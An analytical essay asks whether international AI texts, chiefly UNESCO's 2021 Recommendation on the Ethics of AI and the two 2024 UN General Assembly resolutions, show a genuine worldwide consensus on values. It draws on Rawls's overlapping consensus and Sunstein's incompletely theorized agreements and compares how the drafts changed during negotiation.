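# Intergovernmental AI agreements as evidence of worldwide value consensus

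## What agreement between states could show about shared values

Since 2021, governments have adopted several international texts on artificial intelligence. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima Process. The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted two resolutions on non-military AI in March and July 2024. That September the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a treaty on AI for signature. The texts differ in membership and legal force, but they share much of their vocabulary, such as human rights, fairness, transparency and safety.

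Officials and commentators often treat the breadth of this agreement as evidence about values. UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, called the Recommendation the first global normative framework for AI (UN News, 2021). She told journalists in Paris that many people had doubted whether 193 states could find common ground (Global Issues, *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI*, 2021). *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* (Computer Weekly) described the adoption as unanimous and the text as an attempt to define common values. When the General Assembly adopted the first of its 2024 resolutions, the American ambassador said that its members had spoken in one voice.

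Scholars make similar claims. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a study of international AI governance texts, describes the Recommendation as the only AI document to rest on a consensus of all recognised countries, and says that 193 countries signed it. Neither statement is quite right. The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time, as *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out, and states do not sign UNESCO recommendations. UNESCO and the UN each had 193 members in 2021, but their memberships differed. Both errors are small, but they make the agreement look larger or firmer than it was.

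Such remarks rest on the argument that nearly every government has accepted a list of values for AI, so humanity shares those values and AI systems used around the world can follow them.

### Why AI designers look for values that everyone can accept

A company trains a language model once and then offers it to people of every religion and political outlook. The designers' choices partly determine how the model answers all of these people when they ask about blasphemy or what a daughter owes her parents.

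In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that designers should look for principles that people with different outlooks can each accept, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it in. In his view, no existing theory is secure enough, and even a designer who had found the right one could not persuade everyone else with evidence and argument. A system built on it would impose one group's values on the rest, which can amount to domination when the technology is powerful.

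One could align AI country by country, fitting each system to the public morality of the society around it. Gabriel thinks that works only up to a point. Some oppressive practices have wide local support, and governing a territory does not by itself give anyone the right to decide how people there use AI. Decent societies also clash, often because each holds its own moral view in good faith. And AI may not divide neatly along national borders. Gabriel compares it to the internet, whose basic protocols spread certain design choices around the world despite governments' efforts to localise it.

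Gabriel looks for principles with worldwide support and first examines the doctrine of human rights. People support it for different reasons. Some hold human life sacred, some think of rights as the terms of a contract between citizen and state, and others value them as a tried method of promoting welfare. Gabriel cites work that finds justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, but he keeps his conclusion conditional. Other writers are less hesitant. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) proposes human rights as a basis for aligning AI across cultures because they capture a limited set of especially important claims with widespread support. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) treats the consensus as already observable in China, Africa and South America as well as the West, though only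 "to some extent" and often under other names.

At least one developer has drawn on a text of this sort. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2023), which set out principles for the company's language model, Claude, referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. Anthropic replaced that version in January 2026. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) observed that the new version does not mention human rights by name, though some of its standards, such as privacy and equal treatment, overlap with them.

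Gabriel also discusses two approaches that don't depend on existing agreement. Designers could ask what principles people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or their place in society, or they could combine individual preferences by some fair rule. The first requires a clearer picture of future AI than anyone has, and he calls the obstacles to the second formidable. These difficulties help explain the appeal of a list that governments have already adopted.

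### Overlapping consensus, modus vivendi and incompletely theorized agreement

People can accept the same rule as a truce or because they think it is morally right. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, later reworked as Lecture IV of his book *Political Liberalism*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1987) asked how a democracy whose citizens will never share a religion or a philosophy of life could be more than a truce. His answer was an *overlapping consensus*, in which each party affirms the same political principles on moral grounds from within its own wider outlook. In his model case, a religious believer supports the basic liberties because her faith leads to a principle of toleration, and a follower of Kant or Mill supports them because of a liberal moral theory. A third citizen has no wider theory to derive them from but finds that the political values normally outweigh whatever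 opposes them.

A *modus vivendi* is an agreement each party keeps only because it suits its present interests and bargaining power. Rawls gives the example of a treaty between two states whose aims conflict. Prudent negotiators draft it so that neither side gains by breaking it, but both remain ready to pursue their goals at the other's expense if conditions change. To distinguish such an agreement from one based on shared values, Rawls asks what a party would do if it became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants might tolerate each other while neither could win, but both believed that a ruler had a duty to repress heresy, so toleration would have ended as soon as either side prevailed. Rawls also thought that the parties to such a truce can come to support it out of conviction.

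An *incompletely theorized agreement* is agreement at one level, such as on a rule or a slogan, among people who disagree at another. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described parties to legal disputes who agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without settling fundamental principles. When they get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), he also described people who are sharply divided on larger questions but agree on abstract formulas, such as freedom of speech or equality under the law. Constitution-makers depend on such formulas. A *thin agreement* is agreement on a formula of this kind that consists of general value words and leaves open what they require in particular cases.

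People can agree on a rule in different ways. Suppose a block of flats bans loud music after ten at night. The residents have an overlapping consensus if they each keep the rule for moral reasons of their own. A devout family might keep it because their religion commands care for neighbours, and a student because she thinks everyone has an equal claim to sleep. Either would still keep it if their own friends bought every other flat in the building. The rule is a modus vivendi if a drummer and a trumpeter each keep quiet only because the other could retaliate, so that the drummer starts playing when the trumpeter moves out. If the rule is instead "Be considerate about noise", the residents may all sign it but have only a thin, incompletely theorized agreement. The drummer might take it to mean quiet after midnight, while a nurse who works nights takes it to cover the afternoon.

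These categories can overlap. Rawls's two terms concern why the parties keep to an agreement, and Sunstein's concerns how far the agreement extends, so a vague notice that everybody signs to avoid an argument is both a modus vivendi and incompletely theorized. Rawls also saw a danger in vagueness, writing that agreement on a conception of justice is "worthless" unless people agree on how to assess evidence and how to decide what the principles require in a particular situation.

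Rawls's vocabulary fits governments imperfectly. He was writing about the citizens of a constitutional democracy, who he supposed had three centuries of democratic thought behind them and already implicitly shared many political ideas. He mentioned relations between states in a footnote, as a further case to try once the domestic one had a reasonably satisfactory answer. Anyone who speaks of a global overlapping consensus on AI is extending the idea to parties that share far fewer of those political ideas. The extension may be sound, but it needs its own evidence.

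### How states put agreement on record

Governments have several ways of attaching themselves to a text, and some reveal much more than others.

The UN usually agrees on texts through *adoption by consensus*, which means adopting a text without a vote because no state formally objects. States do not each have to say yes. In legal opinions collected by the secretariat of the UN's commission on international trade law, UNCITRAL (2007), UN lawyers repeatedly concede that the word "consensus" has no authoritative definition, but they are clear that it differs from unanimity. A delegation may dislike part of a text, have its reservation noted and still let it pass. A delegation that stays silent counts as having taken part. The lawyers also distinguish degrees of commitment. "Without a vote" may mean only that nobody objected, whereas an express declaration that a body has acted "by consensus"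 implies a collective effort and a closer association with the result.

The trade law commission's history shows that states can still disagree with decisions recorded as unanimous or adopted by consensus. Its report on its 1973 session recorded a decision on commercial arbitration as unanimous. African states then told another UN body that there had been no consensus on one paragraph, because their representatives had expressed a reservation and still held it. On another occasion, France let the commission send a draft convention to the General Assembly by consensus, but had a statement entered in the report that the draft's shortcomings would discourage states from joining.

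Any single state can prevent a consensus by asking for a vote. In a *recorded vote*, the UN publishes each state's yes, no or abstention, and a simple majority decides most questions, not counting abstentions. Consensus therefore carries some information, since any delegation could have forced a vote and none did. It would carry more if consensus were rarer, but roughly 80 per cent of General Assembly resolutions pass this way, according to *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a United Nations guide for organisers of student conferences. The guide explains that resolutions are only recommendations, and states are less likely to carry out one that they did not vote for. Delegates spend hours over every word to reach consensus. UNCITRAL's secretariat acknowledged that critics of the method complain that it produces the lowest common denominator.

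A government with doubts can make an *explanation of position*, a statement around the time of adoption that sets out how it reads the text or which parts it does not accept. These statements are often more useful than the resolution for finding out what a state agreed to. A government that strongly supports a draft resolution can become a *co-sponsor* by putting its name to the draft before adoption. This requires a deliberate act, whereas a state can join a consensus by staying silent. Co-sponsoring also has a small drawback, because UN practice offers explanations of position to states that did not sponsor the text and discourages sponsors from explaining their votes.

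General Assembly resolutions, the UNESCO Recommendation and the G7's code of conduct are *soft law*, meaning international texts that state norms without creating legal obligations. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* describes this kind of recommendation as a political commitment, a promise of best efforts. A recommendation that every state accepts is no more legally binding than one that half of them opposed.

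Joining a treaty takes more than letting a resolution pass. A state *signs* a treaty to declare that it intends to join, and *ratifies* it to consent to its obligations once it is in force. In many countries, ratification needs the approval of parliament. One would expect a government that ratifies a treaty to mean it more than one that merely lets a resolution pass, and the older human rights treaties provide decades of evidence for testing this.

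### From an adopted text to a shared value

The inference from these acts to the values of humanity has four steps, and each can fail.

1. *States adopted the text, so their governments accept it.* Silence under the consensus procedure can mean assent. It can also mean indifference, or a judgement that the fight was not worth having, and an explanation of position may take back part of what the adoption seemed to grant.
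2. *Governments accept it for moral reasons and not for advantage.* A state may want a good reputation, or a hand in writing rules that foreign companies will have to follow. It is awkward for the claim that Rawls, when he needed a typical modus vivendi, picked a treaty between states.
3. *Their populations share those values.* Delegates speak for governments, some of which never face a contested election. An elected government, too, can accept a principle on which its citizens are divided or have no view.
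4. *The content is definite enough to guide an AI system.* Gabriel asks whether the key terms in AI ethics texts are "placeholders" that conceal disagreement. He cites a survey of 84 sets of AI guidelines by Anna Jobin and colleagues, who found convergence on five principles, among them transparency, privacy, and justice and fairness, together with substantive divergence over what the principles mean and how to implement them. Two governments can both endorse fairness while one means only that a system should be free of harmful bias and the other also cares who gains and who loses from the technology. Those are different specifications for an engineer.

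The claim needs all four assumptions to hold, so it is less certain than any one of them and can be doubtful even when each is plausible. For illustration, if each assumption had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be about 41 per cent.

People may share values even if one of these steps fails. A government may back a text purely for advantage while its citizens sincerely agree with it. The citizens then hold those values, but the government's support is poor evidence that they do. The fourth step can fail even if the first three hold, because people everywhere might sincerely care about fairness and a designer might still not know what to build.

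## The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021)

UNESCO's Recommendation was the first text on AI ethics that a nearly worldwide body of states adopted, and people who argue from intergovernmental agreement to shared values often start with it. Two drafts by independent experts survive from 2020, along with the text that governments approved in June 2021 and a rapporteur's account of who objected to what. Adoption alone reveals little about what any particular government wanted, so the changes governments made, and the ones they asked for and failed to get, are much better evidence.

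### From expert draft to adopted text

In November 2019 UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of all its member states, asked the director-general to submit a draft recommendation in two years. In March 2020 she appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions. They worked online because of the pandemic and finished UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) by 15 May.

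UNESCO then consulted the public. It received more than 800 responses online, and about a thousand people joined regional meetings or citizen workshops. Together, the participants made over 50,000 comments. The experts revised their text in response, and in September UNESCO sent governments its *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

Governments had control from that point. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) describes the negotiations. Forty-eight member states, a quarter of the membership, sent written comments, which UNESCO's staff worked into the text in January and February 2021. Delegates from 102 member states met online for five days in April but got through only a small part of it. They agreed to continue in informal sessions, which took more than 40 hours over three weeks, involved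 130 experts from 70 countries and dealt with over 300 amendments. The formal meeting resumed for five days in June and approved most of the remaining paragraphs one by one. The General Conference adopted the Recommendation by acclamation, without a counted vote. The published edition, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the date as 23 November 2021.

Of the 193 member states, 91 took no part in the intergovernmental meeting that settled the wording. Some may have been satisfied with the draft, while others may have lacked the staff for weeks of online negotiation about a technology they mostly import. The experts wrote in the preamble of their first draft that low- and middle-income countries "have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate", and the negotiators kept the phrase. The evidence that the absent states agreed is that they did not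 object in November.

The rules of the meeting also kept some disagreement out of the text. The chairperson asked delegates to discuss only amendments that were highly important to their countries, concerned substance and preserved the effectiveness of a non-binding document. Many delegates withdrew proposals that attracted no support. When Iran submitted an amendment to the preamble after the deadline, the chairperson did not put it up for discussion. These are sensible ways to finish a long document on time, but they make a delegation's silence on a paragraph weak evidence that it supported the paragraph. The objections that delegates insisted on recording are better evidence of their views.

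### Values, principles and policy areas

UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the negotiators approved in June, has 141 paragraphs. Its core is a list of four values:

- human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity
- the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems
- diversity and inclusiveness
- "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies"

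Ten principles are meant to make the values more concrete: proportionality and avoiding harm, safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and explainability, responsibility, public awareness, and governance that includes many kinds of participants. The Recommendation also sets out what governments should do in eleven policy areas, including data, education, gender, labour and health.

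Some of the Recommendation's provisions are specific enough that an engineer would know roughly what they require, though they might argue about the details. Under the health chapter, users should be able to tell easily whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI system, to refuse the interaction and to ask for a human. Governments should not give AI systems legal personality. A person whose rights are affected by an automated decision should be able to see the reasons and put a case to a named member of staff who can correct the decision. The principle on human oversight is that an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability".

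Other passages are of almost no use to an engineer. The value of interconnected societies requires "an organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity" among people, and it is hard to think of a test of this that a chatbot could pass or fail. Respect for cultural diversity falls in between. It comes with practical suggestions, such as studying how automated translation affects local dialects and making local content easier to find through recommendation algorithms, but it doesn't settle what a system should do when a local custom conflicts with equal treatment.

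The experts' September 2020 draft for UNESCO said that "in any practical context there are inevitable trade-offs" among the values and principles. By June 2021 this had become a statement that there "may be tensions", which a "contextual assessment" should manage. The UNESCO text also requires any limit on human rights to have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. It does not rank the remaining values, and one of its closing paragraphs describes all the values as complementary. The text offers designers some help in choosing between, say, privacy and transparency, but two designers could follow its procedure faithfully and build different systems.

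### What changed between the drafts

Comparing the three texts shows where governments, or UNESCO's staff acting on their comments, departed from the experts' draft. The comparison cannot show which of the two was responsible for many of the changes, because the staff revised the draft in early 2021, before delegates began to negotiate.

| Subject | First version, May 2020 | First draft, September 2020 | Text approved in June 2021 |
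|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristics that make no difference to a person's dignity | List includes sexual orientation and legal status | List includes sexual orientation and gender identity | List omits all three, adds race, colour and descent, and ends with "any other grounds" |
| Life within a community | "Living in harmony" | "Living in harmony and peace" | "Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies" |
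| Life-and-death decisions | No specific rule | "Final human determination should apply" | Same rule, now also for decisions that are hard to reverse |
| Local customs and human rights | Respect for customs, consistent with human rights | Much the same | Adds "due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights" |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | No clause | No clause | AI systems "should not be used" for either |
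| An international legal framework for AI | States should consider one | States should develop and implement one | No clause |

The list of characteristics caused one of the longer disputes. Delegates could not agree on it in April and left the two paragraphs that contained it in brackets, the usual way to mark unsettled wording. A working group drew up a compromise, which the full meeting rejected but delegates later accepted in informal sessions. The text no longer names sexual orientation and gender identity, but "any other grounds" can be read to include them. Governments that protect gay people and governments that imprison them can both accept the sentence because it doesn't settle whether gay people are covered, which makes it an incompletely theorized agreement in Sunstein's sense.

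The loss of "harmony" was different. The experts had described a person as part of a whole that "is diminished when others are diminished", and by September their draft had people "tending towards consensus with others". Officials can use such language against dissenters. In the UNESCO text of June, the whole "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive", people tend towards "care for others", and AI should not undermine "freedom and autonomous decision-making". The British delegation asked where the idea of interconnection came from, and the UNESCO rapporteur's report traced it to Ubuntu, an African ethical tradition often summed up as "I am, because we are". The value stayed in the text, so in this case an idea with non-European roots survived a negotiation between governments and gained more protection for the individual.

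Negotiators weakened the wording on what people may demand from the users of algorithms but strengthened the procedure for reviewing decisions. The September draft gave people "the right to be aware" that an algorithm was making a decision. Some governments wanted to keep to the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and delegates agreed to remove the word "right" here and from references to access to information. In the June text, people "should be fully informed" instead. That text also gives them the chance to have a member of staff review and correct a decision, which the September draft did not.

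Governments also weakened their own obligations. The September text recommended that states apply its provisions, and the June text added "on a voluntary basis". Technologically advanced countries' "obligation of solidarity" with the least advanced became a "responsibility", and a statement that states "must respect" the principles became "should respect". In at least one case the wording became stronger, when "must" replaced "should" in a sentence about protecting the rights of girls and women. The clause on an international legal framework was strengthened between May and September but is missing from the June text. The word "weaponization", which was in the experts' list of ethical issues, is also missing. The June list has "security and policing" and "dual use" instead, and the opening paragraph limits the whole text to matters within UNESCO's mandate.

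Governments added the clause on surveillance or accepted it from UNESCO's staff, extended human control to decisions that are hard to reverse, and stated that human rights take precedence over custom. These additions support the view that governments share some values here. If consensus always produced the lowest common denominator, as critics of the method complain, governments would probably have weakened nearly everything instead.

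How much the Recommendation's strong wording counts as evidence of consensus depends on what governments gave up by accepting it in a voluntary document. Russia and Iran wanted the paragraph on open data to mention domestic legislation. A large majority refused, partly because, according to the UNESCO report, the text was not binding and delegates assumed national laws would still apply. This suggests that delegates could accept firm language because every government kept its own laws. But they are unlikely to have spent more than 40 hours on wording they thought did not matter. Later laws and treaties can borrow wording from recommendations, so a government that expects this has a reason to fight over a phrase even when nothing obliges it to act on it.

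### The objections that governments put on record

Russia and Iran come up most often in the rapporteur's account. Both wanted to delete the reference to the precedence of human rights from the paragraph on local customs and religious traditions. Russia also wanted to delete the reference to customs and traditions, so it was not simply defending tradition against rights. Other delegations thought the paragraph struck a delicate balance between the two, and the original wording stayed. The delegations disagreed about what should prevail when a culture and a right conflict, which is close to the central question an AI designer would want a global agreement to settle.

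Another dispute concerned a paragraph encouraging states to promote "gender diversity" in AI research by offering incentives to girls and women. Russia proposed "gender equality" instead, or the addition of boys and men, and had its concern recorded that not every country recognises the concept of gender diversity. The text also calls for telling people when an algorithm has informed a decision about them. Iran thought that states should be told too, because they are responsible for security and stability. This would significantly broaden the meaning of transparency, from a check on power to something that can also be an instrument of it.

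Several of the remaining objections concerned legal fit more than morality. Russia and Iran were concerned about a reference to protecting whistle-blowers because their legislation made no such distinction. Singapore warned that a general call to share code or datasets could infringe privacy and intellectual property and weaken cybersecurity unless the text specified who would receive them. Singapore and the United Kingdom would have preferred to define privacy in the words of the Universal Declaration, which protects people from "arbitrary interference" and so allows interference that is not arbitrary. Japan did not want to permanently rule out legal personality for AI because there was no international consensus on it.

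The disputes also did not always divide liberal states from authoritarian ones. Russia asked for the paragraph on educational materials to mention minority languages explicitly, because it worried that leaving them out might exclude their speakers. Other delegations believed that "local languages" already covered them. Whatever Russia's motives, the wording it requested was more inclusive than the wording it got.

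The UNESCO report also shows how loosely negotiators use the word "consensus". The rapporteur wrote that the meeting rejected the Russian and Iranian amendment on open data "by consensus", and in the next sentence that Russia asked to have its concern noted. Russia also formally reserved its position on the chapter about monitoring and on the ethical impact assessment, a procedure for examining an AI system's likely effects. Neither Russia nor Iran blocked the adoption in November, and both are among the 193 member states.

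### Which 193 states

UN News reported in its headline that 193 countries had adopted the agreement. Nobody counted votes, so 193 is just the number of UNESCO members in 2021.

That membership included three non-members of the UN (Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue) and did not include Liechtenstein, Israel or the United States. Israel and the United States had both left at the end of 2018. An American delegation attended the 2021 negotiations as an observer but had no part in the decision.

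The absence of the United States matters more than the absence of one country in nearly two hundred normally would, because many of the companies that build the most widely used AI systems are American. The US government has the most direct authority over those companies, and it had neither accepted nor refused the text.

The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023, under President Biden, after the organisation had adopted the Recommendation. On 22 July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again, for the third time according to Africanews' *US leaves UNESCO again* (2025). The State Department's spokesperson said that membership was "not in the national interest of the United States" and accused the agency of advancing "divisive social and cultural causes", Michigan Public (2025) reported. UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency*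 (2025) put the departure at the end of December 2026, and Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* specifies 31 December. As of early October 2026, the United States is still a member.

The administration's stated reasons for withdrawing concern UNESCO as a whole, and the United States also left during Trump's first term, before the Recommendation existed, so the withdrawal does not show that the administration rejected the Recommendation itself. Still, the text has a policy area on gender, under which governments are to encourage private funding of companies with clear female representation "through affirmative action principles". An administration with these complaints seems unlikely to accept that passage today. A government's assent reflects the views of the people in office at the time, and one American administration rejoined UNESCO only for the next to give notice within about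 two years.

### Assessment and reporting

The Recommendation contains no penalties, and its follow-up depends on each government's willingness. UNESCO undertook to develop two main tools, and published both in 2023. The readiness assessment examines how prepared a country is to apply the text, covering its laws, institutions, economy, infrastructure and culture. The ethical impact assessment is for particular AI systems. When the Recommendation was adopted, Azoulay said that UNESCO would ask all 193 members "to report regularly on their progress and practices", according to UN News.

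Governments had scaled back these arrangements during drafting. The September 2020 draft included a published index comparing national policies on AI ethics, which would have shown which countries lagged behind. The June text has no such index. The September draft also referred to "globally accepted" assessment methods, which the June text replaced with UNESCO's own. During the informal sessions, delegates added the word "interested" so that UNESCO would carry out readiness assessments only with member states that wanted them.

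Russia considered this insufficient. It argued that both assessments should be available only on request, that the chapter emphasized evaluation too much, and that evaluating was not UNESCO's job. Many delegations disagreed. UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences told the meeting that the agency's role was to support governments and that its mandate included practical tools of this kind.

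Participation in an assessment is somewhat better evidence of acceptance than adoption was, because a government that volunteers has to answer questions and open its policies to outsiders, while one that simply does not oppose a text does neither. But a ministry may want free expert advice on building an AI industry, and it can learn a great deal about its own data centres and universities without changing its mind about human rights. To judge whether governments share values, it would be more useful to know whether they changed a law or dropped a project because of what an assessment found.

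### Social scoring and mass surveillance

The last sentence of paragraph 26 is probably the best-known in the document: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Social scoring usually means rating people on their conduct or personal traits and treating them better or worse based on the rating. UN News reported that the Recommendation "explicitly bans" both uses, but "bans" is too strong, because the sentence says "should not" and states apply the Recommendation voluntarily. In *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that monitors automated decision-making, welcomed the language on mass surveillance and remarked that the European Commission's draft AI law had nothing like it. The group also acknowledged that the Recommendation is non-binding.

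Neither expert draft contained this sentence. It was added after September 2020, when governments had begun to comment, and they approved it in June 2021. The sentence is appealing as evidence of shared values because it is short, is worded as a negative and, unlike the clauses on solidarity, rules something out.

Yet some of the governments that accepted the Recommendation were running large surveillance programmes at the time. In Xinjiang, in western China, police combined camera footage, checkpoint records and phone data to pick out residents for investigation. Democracies also had surveillance programmes. In May 2021, between the two sessions of the UNESCO meeting, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's former system for intercepting communications in bulk had violated the right to privacy, though it held that bulk interception could be lawful with proper safeguards.

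One explanation is that these governments did not think the sentence applied to them. The Recommendation defines neither social scoring nor mass surveillance, so a security ministry can sincerely condemn mass surveillance while describing its own cameras as crime prevention and its interception as targeted. If that is what happened, China and Britain agreed on the phrase but not on what it forbids, and a developer could not use their agreement to decide whether to sell a face-recognition system to a city's police. Other governments may have understood that the sentence applied to them and accepted it because they could ignore it without consequence.

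UNESCO could reply that a recommendation sets a standard for states to work towards, and that nobody should expect them to meet it immediately. The text supports this reading by describing its values as "motivating ideals", and Azoulay said that it gave states "the responsibility to apply it at their level". The reply is reasonable, since people who sincerely value honesty still lie, and many governments have accepted a norm years before their police did. But the standard should eventually have some effect on what governments do. A government that took the clause seriously would at some point scale back a programme, or at least feel obliged to explain why the clause did not cover it.

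## The two General Assembly resolutions of 2024

The United States had no say in UNESCO's Recommendation, but less than three years later it drafted the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, 78/265, which the Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024. On 1 July the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, from a Chinese draft on *capacity-building*, the UN's term for helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use a technology themselves. No state asked for a vote on either resolution, and the United States and China co-sponsored each other's texts.

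This appears to be better evidence of shared values than the UNESCO adoption, because the two governments with the most influence over advanced AI are trade and military rivals, yet each endorsed principles the other had proposed. How much that proves depends on what the words commit them to and what they gave up to agree.

### The American text

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) has thirteen numbered operative paragraphs, which set out what the Assembly resolves or recommends. In the preamble, governments define "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems as, among other things, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, protective of privacy and fully respectful of human rights. The definition covers only non-military systems, from early design to decommissioning. According to *The UN General Assembly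 Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a note in the American Journal of International Law, the phrase comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. The order also directed officials to lead efforts towards an international framework for AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the phrase remains in the resolution.

The American text about safe AI begins with development rather than safety or rights. In paragraph 1 the Assembly resolves to bridge digital divides between and within countries. In paragraph 2 it presents safe AI as a way to reach the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims the UN set for 2030, including on poverty, health and education. In paragraph 4 it calls on states to help developing countries with funding, internet connections, data, computing power and technology transfer. The paragraph on human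 rights comes after these.

Paragraph 6 lists seventeen kinds of measures that states should promote "where appropriate" and in line with their national priorities. Several are concrete enough to be useful to engineers. Developers should look for risks before they deploy a system, and users and outsiders should be able to report faults and misuse afterwards. AI-generated content should carry a watermark or label where technically feasible. People affected by automated decisions should get notice and an explanation, and the Assembly suggests human review as one form of oversight. Governments did not rank the measures. The one against algorithmic bias should not disproportionately affect other people's beneficial uses of AI, but the resolution does not define "disproportionately".

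The resolution comes closest to a prohibition in paragraph 5, under which states should "refrain from or cease the use" of any AI that is "impossible to operate" lawfully under international human rights law, or that creates "undue risks" for people's rights. In Derechos Digitales' *Joint statement*, a group of civil society organisations welcomed the resolution and noted that people far from the UN benefit when states clarify how international law applies to fields like AI. They have a point, since a government that now claimed its AI systems were not subject to human rights law would be contradicting a text it had sponsored or allowed to pass.

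But the test is very easy to pass. A system fails only if it is *impossible* to operate lawfully, and a police force can nearly always describe a lawful way to run its cameras, such as requiring warrants and setting a deadline for deleting the footage. "Undue risks" is broader, but governments did not settle who decides which risks are undue. The clause also covers only use, so a government could read it as allowing companies to build such a system and sell it abroad. The resolution has no equivalent of UNESCO's sentence against social scoring and mass surveillance. Its preamble takes note of the UNESCO Recommendation, which in UN usage implies neither approval nor disapproval.

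Mishra's UN News report, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, described the text as the Assembly's first resolution on "regulating" AI. The American Journal of International Law note more exactly describes the Assembly as setting goals and principles without creating rules or starting work on a treaty.

### The Chinese text

The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) has fifteen operative paragraphs, and the first opens by repeating word for word the American resolution's commitment to bridge digital divides. Most of the others concern help between countries. Developed countries, and developing countries that can afford it, should offer training, technical assistance, joint research laboratories and technology transfer. States should also include AI in their development plans.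 The preamble describes poverty as the greatest global challenge for sustainable development and adds that states should have "equal opportunities" to design, develop and use AI.

Neither resolution contains the word "sovereignty", which commentators often associate with China's position on AI. China's draft includes the idea as a condition on nearly every offer of help. Four of its fifteen paragraphs defer to the needs, circumstances or priorities of the countries concerned, so that outsiders who pay for a country's data centre do not also choose its AI policy. The American text has similar language in places. In its list of what states must respect, the Chinese text puts international law and the UN Charter, in which members affirmed their sovereign equality, before human rights.

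In the Chinese text, governments agreed that human rights "must be respected" and that national AI strategies should promote and protect them. They also called for measures against racism and other algorithmic bias, and for removing barriers that women, Indigenous peoples, people with disabilities and others face. However, the text omits most of the mechanisms in the American one.

| Subject | American draft, March 2024 | Chinese draft, July 2024 |
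|---|---|---|
| First commitment | Bridge digital divides | Bridge digital divides, and cooperate on capacity-building |
| AI that cannot comply with human rights law | States should refrain from or cease using it | No clause |
| Privacy | Part of the definition of trustworthy AI, and of several measures | No mention |
| Testing before deployment, incident reports, labels on AI content | States should encourage them | No mention |
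| Automated decisions about people | Notice, explanation and human oversight | No mention |
| "Non-discriminatory business environment" | States recognise a need to collaborate on one | The Assembly calls on the international community to provide one |
| Follow-up | No report requested | The Secretary-General should report on developing countries' difficulties |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

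These omissions probably don't mean much. The second resolution covers a narrower subject and reaffirms the first in its preamble, so its sponsors could say they didn't need to repeat everything. The missing privacy clause is a little more suspicious, because China's draft copies most of the American definition of trustworthy AI and stops just before the words "privacy preserving". But the same cut removed "responsible", which no government opposes, and the sentence continues with phrases about AI for good and a people-centred information society. Whoever edited it may have wanted space for China's preferred vocabulary.

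Neither resolution mentions democracy or freedom of expression, although Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, told the Assembly while introducing her draft that AI was strengthening democracies and helping people document human rights abuses. Both also exclude military AI, which states took up in separate resolutions later that year. At the time of the March resolution, the United States was gathering support outside the Assembly for its own declaration on military AI, which had the support of 54 countries according to the American Journal of International Law note. The two resolutions won such wide acceptance partly because states did not have to agree on how far a machine may decide whom to kill, which is one of the hardest moral questions about AI.

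### Why each rival backed the other's text

Little about the negotiations is public. Lederer reported for the Associated Press that American officials had negotiated for several months with more than 120 countries, including Russia, China and Cuba (*The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is ...*, 2024). The draft dated 11 March had 55 sponsors, not including China or Russia. Three days later, many of the supporters issued the *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (EEAS, 2024), and Thomas-Greenfield told journalists that the draft had "broad consensus from Member States" (United Nations, 2024). By the time the Assembly adopted the draft on 21 March, China had become a sponsor.

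China's draft moved faster in its final stage. Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) reproduces the text, dated 25 June, which the Assembly adopted six days later with the same fifteen paragraphs. Delegates had therefore settled the wording in private, as they had in March. UNESCO's rapporteur recorded who wanted to delete what, but there is no such account of these negotiations, so it is much harder to tell which clauses a government fought for and which it only tolerated.

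The United States and China each had reasons for wanting a resolution of their own. In his order, Biden had told officials to take the lead abroad, and Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, told the Associated Press that the United States had chosen the Assembly "to have a truly global conversation". China had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Zhu Rongsheng, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the July resolution was in line with the initiative's core principles. He also warned that competition between major powers could widen the gap between technologically strong and weak countries.

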